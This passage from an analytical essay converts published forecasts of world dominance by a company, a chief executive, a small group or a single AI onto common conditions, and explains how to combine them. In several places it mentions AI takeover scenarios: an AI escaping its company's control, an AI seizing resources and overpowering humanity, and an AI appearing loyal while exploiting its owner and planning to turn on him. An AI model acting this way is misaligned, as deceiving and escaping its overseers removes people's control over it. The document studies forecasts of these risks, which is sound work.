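More games would narrow the bound, and the AI Futures team hopes to provide them. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a planned online version in which language models could play the other characters, so millions of people could take part without a facilitator. A million games would measure the rate of single winners almost exactly, but only for that game, with its starting positions, its rules and the behavior of its language models. If those models made peace too readily, they would do so in every game, and a larger sample wouldn't correct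 the error.

An online version would be more useful for testing how the rules affect the outcome. Organisers could define a single winner in advance and randomly assign players to versions that differ by one rule. If 10% of games with two-year turns and 60% of games with three-month turns ended with a single winner, the longer turns would have caused most of the ties in the slower version.

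## Restating the estimates on common conditions

Each published probability assumes its own conditions and has its own deadline. Some can be converted to common conditions with arithmetic, but the conversion usually requires at least one more number, which the original forecasters often didn't give.

### Four steps to dominance

To gain lasting dominance through a lead in AI, an actor has to get through four steps. The chance that this happens by a given date is:

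P(dominance) = P(AGI in time) × P(large lead, given AGI) × P(decisive, given a large lead) × P(used and kept, given that it is decisive)

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the steps don't have to be independent. "In time" means early enough for the other steps to happen before the deadline.

Existing forecasts allow a rough version of this calculation. In 2026, Metaculus users thought there was a 75% chance that the first general AI would arrive by October 2036. They also gave a 5% chance that a company would be dominant five years after it arrived, which covers the other three steps together. If that 5% applies whether general AI arrives early or late, the chance that it arrives by October 2036 and a company is dominant five years later is 0.75 × 0.05, or just under 4%.

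The formula leaves out some routes to dominance. A slow political union of the kind Bostrom described doesn't require a lead in AI. An AI could also take over before it met any definition of AGI, for instance if it were superb at hacking but mediocre at everything else. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, raised this second possibility as an objection to splitting existential risk into the chance of AGI and the chance of disaster given AGI. With accurate inputs, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on the chance that one actor dominates by any route.

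### How takeoff speed changes the result

The chance that a lead is decisive depends on how fast economies are growing. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. At that pace, a country one year behind an otherwise identical country is about 2% smaller. If both economies doubled every year, the country behind would be half the size of the other. If growth sped up as an economy got bigger, the larger country would grow faster, so its share of world output would keep rising.

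Forethought also considers resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it could take only a share proportional to its output, space resources might help an already dominant country stay dominant but wouldn't make a country dominant. They would then affect the last step in the formula, keeping the advantage, more than the third step.

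The next table shows how takeoff speed can affect the result. All the numbers are made up, and a large lead means at least three months.

| Length of takeoff | Large lead | Decisive, given a large lead | Used and kept, given that it is decisive | Dominance, given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| About a year | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Several years | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% |

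The chance of dominance given AGI is the average of the last column's entries, weighted by the probability of each kind of takeoff. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a takeoff lasting weeks, 40% to one lasting about a year and 40% to one lasting several years. Her chance of dominance given AGI is 0.2 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 6.2%. If she also gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving in time, the result is about 5%. Almost two-thirds of that comes from a takeoff lasting weeks, although she gives such a takeoff only a 20% chance.

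Someone who gave the same three takeoffs probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would estimate a 9.3% chance of dominance, and someone who gave them 5%, 25% and 70% would estimate 2.1%. Their estimates differ more than fourfold, even though they agree about every number in the table and about when AGI will arrive.

Forecasters can skip the sum by imagining only the scenario they consider typical. *AI safety forecasting questions* describes this as easier, but warns that each forecaster then answers for a different scenario. This shortcut can also change the estimate considerably. The forecaster who gives 70% to a takeoff of several years would answer 0.4% if she considered only that case, compared with her full estimate of 2.1%.

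### A chief executive as dictator

The AI Futures Project's guesses of 2%–20% for a chief executive becoming dictator apply only if no AI takes over, so a 50% chance of an AI takeover reduces them by half, to 1%–10%. A 10% chance of a takeover would give 1.8%–18%, and a 90% chance would give 0.2%–2%.

This calculation uses the same chance of takeover for everyone, but the people who gave the guesses may disagree about that too. Suppose the person who guessed 20% thinks a takeover has a 20% chance, and the person who guessed 2% thinks it has an 80% chance. Multiplying each guess by the chance of no takeover gives overall estimates of 16% and 0.4%, which differ by a factor of 40 instead of ten. If the two takeover estimates are swapped, the overall estimates are 4% and 1.6%, which differ by a factor of only 2.5.

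There is some reason to expect the wider gap. The AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive is less likely to seize power if alignment (getting AIs to have the goals their developers intend) is so hard that it requires a government-coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may therefore think an AI takeover is likely and a dictator unlikely.

The conversion also treats rule by a chief executive and rule by an AI as separate outcomes. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive with a loyal AI looks basically the same from the outside as one whose AI is exploiting him and will turn on him later. An observer could count both as a victory for the company, possibly for years.

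A dictator might not dominate the world. In the project's story, China still has a superintelligent AI, though a weaker one, and it negotiates with the chief executive over how to divide Earth and space. If half of the dictatorships counted in the guesses also fell short of controlling the whole world, the probability of world domination would be 0.5% to 5%.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post doubted that a loyal AI's subtle manipulation of politics would multiply the odds of a dictatorship by more than ten. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a chance of about 2.4% to 20%. The commenter thought the chance without manipulation was too small for such an increase to make a dictatorship likely, but called the whole judgement a low-confidence guess.

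An estimate that counts any single ruler, human or AI, has to include takeovers by one AI. If the chance of an AI takeover is 50% and a third of takeovers leave one AI in charge, takeovers by one AI contribute about 17 percentage points, bringing the total to between 18% and 27%. The one-third comes from researchers whom Clarke and colleagues surveyed in 2020. They were dividing up the risk of an existential catastrophe, so it may not apply to takeovers in general. Without an estimate of that share, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 60%. Presidents and small groups who seize power would add to the total, but the AI Futures Project's guesses don't cover them.

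### Two Metaculus forecasts at once

The 33% for a singleton and the 5% for a dominant company are estimates for different events, but an assumption about ownership connects them. Suppose that whenever one AI system produces over half of world output, the company that owns it dominates the world economy. A dominant company must then be at least as likely as such a system.

Let *q* be the chance that explosive growth starts early enough for the system to reach that share within five years of AGI. Metaculus users put the chance of a singleton at 33% given such growth, so the chance of a dominant company is at least 0.33 × *q*. If the chance of a dominant company is 5%, *q* is at most 0.05 ÷ 0.33, or about 15%.

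The two forecasts are seven months apart, but using figures from the same date changes the ceiling little. In November 2025, the figures were 33% for a singleton and, according to the list beside Aldred's question, 6% for a dominant company, which give a ceiling of 18%. In October 2024, they were 50% and 7%, which give a ceiling of 14%.

The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- **The company keeps control of its system.** A government could seize it, or the AI could escape. If a company stayed in charge of only half of such systems, the ceiling would double to 30%.
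- **Companies can't dominate in any other way.** If two of the five percentage points came from companies with a smaller share of output, only three would be left for this route, and the ceiling would fall to 9%.
- **The system rises quickly enough.** The singleton question allows five years from transformative AI, while the company question counts from AGI. A boom that began four years after AGI would leave the system one year to reach half of world output, so 33% would be too high for that case.
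- **An early boom is as likely as a late one to produce a singleton.** An early boom probably means a faster takeoff, which would favour a single winner. If the chance of a singleton were 50% in those futures, the ceiling would be 10%.
- **Transformative AI means an actual boom.** In the definition by Cotra that Metaculus quotes, AI qualifies if it would raise growth to 20–30% "if used everywhere it would be profitable to use". Software could meet that definition while slow adoption kept growth at 5%.

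Two other sets of forecasts partly support such a low upper limit. The 2026 forecasts for economic growth five years after AGI had an upper quartile of 11.6%, so the forecast chance of growth above 20% was below one in four. In February 2026, the median date for transformative AI in *Transformative AI Date* (will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett, 2023) was May 2040, almost ten years after the median for the first general AI.

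The forecasts were harder to reconcile in mid-2025. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) then gave an upper quartile of 23.3% for growth, so the chance of growth above 20% was over a quarter. A month later, the chance of a dominant company was only 3%. With a 33% chance of a singleton, those figures are compatible only if companies control at most about 36% of the systems that produce over half of world output.

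A separate forecast seems to contradict the 15% ceiling. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* collects forecasts of when world output will first be 25% higher than in any previous year. In July 2026, the median was 3.35 years after AGI, which implies a better than even chance of at least one explosive year within the five-year window. But forecasters disagree widely about the date. In October 2025, the middle half of their answers ran from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.9 years after it, according to the list beside Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020).

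The contradiction may come from how the questions measure growth. If output grew by 3% a year for four years and then by 25% in the fifth, average growth over the five years would be about 7.1%, close to the 7.4% median. Both medians could then be right, if the growth question measures a five-year average. A boom that late would leave an AI system hardly any time to reach half of world output, so a dominant company could still be unlikely. But the forecasters may just have been inconsistent. Pfau found that Metaculus forecasts on AI and extinction don't always agree with each other.

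The overall chance of a singleton by a given date also depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive. If transformative AI has an even chance of arriving by May 2040, the chance of a singleton within the following five years is about 17%. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that world output would double within four years at some point before 2050, which requires average growth of about 19% a year. Using 34% instead of 50% gives an 11% chance of a singleton.

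Both results may miss a hostile singleton. The commenter on the Samotsvety post pointed out that GDP might collapse if an AI overpowered humanity and seized all available resources. Such an AI would dominate the world without a boom in GDP, so the commenter preferred a question about energy use.

### A survey that assumes a catastrophe

The survey by Clarke and colleagues gives the chance that a single world-dominating AI caused a catastrophe, assuming that AI has caused one. To find the overall chance that a single AI dominates, a forecaster also needs the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and the chance that a single AI dominates without one.

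P(single AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(single AI, given catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(single AI, given no catastrophe)

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe vary a lot. The experts in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gave an average of 17% for human extinction by 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. Metaculus users gave 2% for a similar question, which is listed beside *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Both define extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

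The survey's mean answer for each named scenario was 15% to 18%. Multiplying this by the experts' average of 17% gives about a 3% chance of a catastrophe caused by a single AI. The median answers were 10% to 12.5%, and multiplying these by Metaculus users' 2% gives about 0.2%.

Those results are probably too low even for catastrophes. The survey asked about existential catastrophes, including ones humanity could survive, which a base rate for extinction leaves out. The survey also had no deadline, while both extinction estimates stop at 2100.

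The chance that a single AI dominates without a catastrophe has a much larger effect, but the survey did not cover it. With the experts' base rate, the overall chance would be 3% if this chance were zero and 86% if every future without a catastrophe had a single dominant AI. With the Metaculus base rate, the limits are about 0.2% and 98%. The survey therefore provides a lower limit but no useful upper limit. A forecaster who used the experts' base rate and put the missing chance at 10% would get a total of about 11%, mostly from her own estimate rather than the survey.

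Combining the survey's answers is even less reliable because respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The averages for different scenarios may therefore come from different groups of people. In the comments, Maxime Riche used the results to compare the importance of different kinds of AI safety work. Sam Clarke doubted the comparison because the respondents were very uncertain and the scenarios overlapped.

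### Figures that can't be converted

Converting some of the other figures requires a number that is itself what the reader wants to know. Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) has a median forecast of 25.4% for the largest share of computing capacity that any organisation will hold on 1 January 2028. This figure measures only computing capacity, and the organisation might have three rivals of about the same size or dozens of tiny ones. Turning its share into a chance of dominance would require an estimate of how likely a holder of 25% is to dominate, and nobody seems to have published one.

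The same problem affects the Council on Foreign Relations' slider scores and the likelihood scores in Kilian's survey. Best-model prices give the chance that a company leads a ranking on a certain day. Converting them into a chance of dominance would require knowing how likely such a leader is to go on to dominate, and without more information that likelihood could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Forecasts of who builds AGI first can at least provide an upper limit on a company's chance of dominating. If only the first company to build AGI could dominate, Alphabet's chance of dominating couldn't exceed its 33% chance of being first. But this limit doesn't hold if a company in second place could steal the first company's model or buy that company.

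Someone would have to estimate how closely the game resembles reality before converting a count of its endings into a probability. Counting the endings in a scenario collection such as CFG's gives no probability.

Aschenbrenner never gave odds, so the ones inferred from his argument aren't forecasts either. Delaney gave odds only on whether deterrence works, so estimating the chance of American dominance from them would require further numbers.

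Verbal estimates are even harder to convert than numerical ones. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* calls some of the mechanisms behind the risk "decently likely", including AI replacing workers and feedback loops that give some developers a large lead. Reading that as 40% would give a probability for the mechanisms, but not for one actor dominating. Forethought considers a company outgrowing the rest of the world "strikingly plausible", but less likely than a country doing so. This ranks the two outcomes, so anyone who accepts the ranking and gives a country a 10% chance should give a company less.

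### The main estimates compared

The restated ranges in the table below are conditional on someone building AGI, with the other conditions removed where possible. The range for a dominant company allows for a chance of extinction between 1% and 60%. The restated 19% for a singleton uses Metaculus users' estimate of a 57% chance that growth reaches 30% within 15 years of human-level AI.

| Event | Actor | Condition | Deadline | Method | Stated figure | Restated range |
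|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominates the world economy | Company | AGI, and humanity survives | Five years after AGI | Forecasts by 78 Metaculus users | 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Becomes dictator | A company's chief executive | No AI takeover | None | Guesses by the AI Futures Project | 2% to 20% | 1% to 10% if takeover has a 50% chance; 0.2% to 18% if it has a 10% to 90% chance |
| Produces over half of world output | One AI system, whoever controls it | Transformative AI | Five years after transformative AI | Forecasts by 59 Metaculus users | 33% | About 19%; 33% if a boom is certain |
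| Outgrows every government before a second superintelligence exists | One AI, whoever controls it | None | None | Anthis's judgement | 75% | 0% to 75% for lasting dominance by that AI |
| Seizes power in the United States | A small group | None | 30 years | Davidson's answer in an interview | About 10% | 0% to 10% for a coup that leads to world domination |
| Fast takeoff ends the world | AI | None | None | Hanania's paraphrase of Hanson | Under 1% | No upper limit on dominance, since the world may survive it |
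| Dominates the world and causes a catastrophe | One hostile AI | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | None | Survey by Clarke and colleagues | Median of 10% to 12.5% | At least 0.2% to 3%; no useful upper limit |

Anthis and Davidson didn't make their estimates conditional on AGI, so their upper limits apply only if AGI is practically certain. If AGI had a 90% chance of being developed and the events they estimate couldn't happen without it, the limits would rise to 83% for Anthis and 11% for Davidson.

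The stated figures differ by a factor of more than 75, but much of that difference arises because they are estimates of different events. If an AI takeover has a 50% chance, the restated estimates for a company or its chief executive range from about 1% to 10%. Most of the remaining tenfold difference was already present between members of the AI Futures Project's team.

The estimates are closer for a single ruler of any kind, human or AI. Adding takeovers by one AI to the AI Futures Project's guesses gives 18% to 27%, and the singleton forecast gives about 19% to 33%. But this agreement depends on the assumed 50% chance of an AI takeover. The first range would be 5% to 21% with a 10% chance and 30% to 32% with a 90% chance. Forecasters would still disagree about how likely an AI takeover is even if they all answered the same question about dominance.

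Some of the remaining tenfold difference may also come from wording. In one section of a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, Pfau found ambiguity that he thought could explain up to a tenfold disagreement in probabilities. The AI Futures Project doesn't define "dictator" precisely, so its team members may have had different events in mind.

### Why a simple average would mislead

The seven stated figures in the table average 21%, using the middle of each range and 1% for "under 1%". This average isn't the probability of any event, because the figures cover outcomes as different as a coup in one country, a brief monopoly and the end of the world, and are conditional on incompatible things. Leaving out Anthis's estimate would lower the average to 12% without any new evidence about the chance of dominance.

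Pooling estimates makes more sense when people have answered the same question on the same conditions, but the result still depends on the method. The ordinary average of 2% and 20% is 11%. Another method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back, which gives 6.7%. Adding a third answer of 0.01% would lower the ordinary average to 7.3% and the geometric result to 0.8%. The median of the three answers would be 2%.

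An ordinary average gives a lot of influence to high answers when most people consider an event unlikely. A geometric average is more sensitive to answers close to zero, which people often give carelessly. The median is less affected by both. The choice can change the result considerably. In October 2024, Metaculus users' median forecast for a dominant company was half the mean.

Anyone combining the estimates also has to decide how much weight to give each person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected the views of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, and 38 highly accurate forecasters. Weighting all 159 people equally would give the economists 43% of the total weight, because more of them took part. Weighting the three groups equally would reduce the economists' share to a third. The members of a group may also have read the same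 essays and copied each other's reasoning, in which case ten similar answers contain much less information than ten independent ones.

Each forecaster's estimate should also be converted before the estimates are pooled. Suppose one forecaster gives a large lead a 90% chance and thinks such a lead has a 10% chance of being decisive, while another gives 10% and 90%. Both put the chance of a decisive lead at 9%. Averaging their answers to each step gives 50% and 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%, far higher than either believes.

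McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem. They built trees of questions that show how an expert's estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI would change if an earlier event happened. Different experts had answered different questions, so for their diagrams the researchers multiplied the whole group's average risk of 17% by the average relative change for each event. They warn that such averages sometimes give quite different results from calculations made for each expert separately.

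Nobody seems to have published a similar tree for dominance, or a comparison of the existing dominance estimates on common conditions. The closest thing may be a database of existential risk estimates kept by the forum user MichaelA. He added the results from Clarke and colleagues under a separate heading for conditional estimates, which keeps readers from mistaking them for overall probabilities but doesn't convert them.

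In a tree for dominance, the same people would estimate every step in the formula, including the chance of each kind of takeoff. McCaslin and colleagues' results suggest this could be worth the effort. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular questions from forecasting sites, according to eight skilled forecasters. But the work took 24 interviews and 75 new questions, and the forecasters had to estimate very small probabilities over long periods, often quickly.
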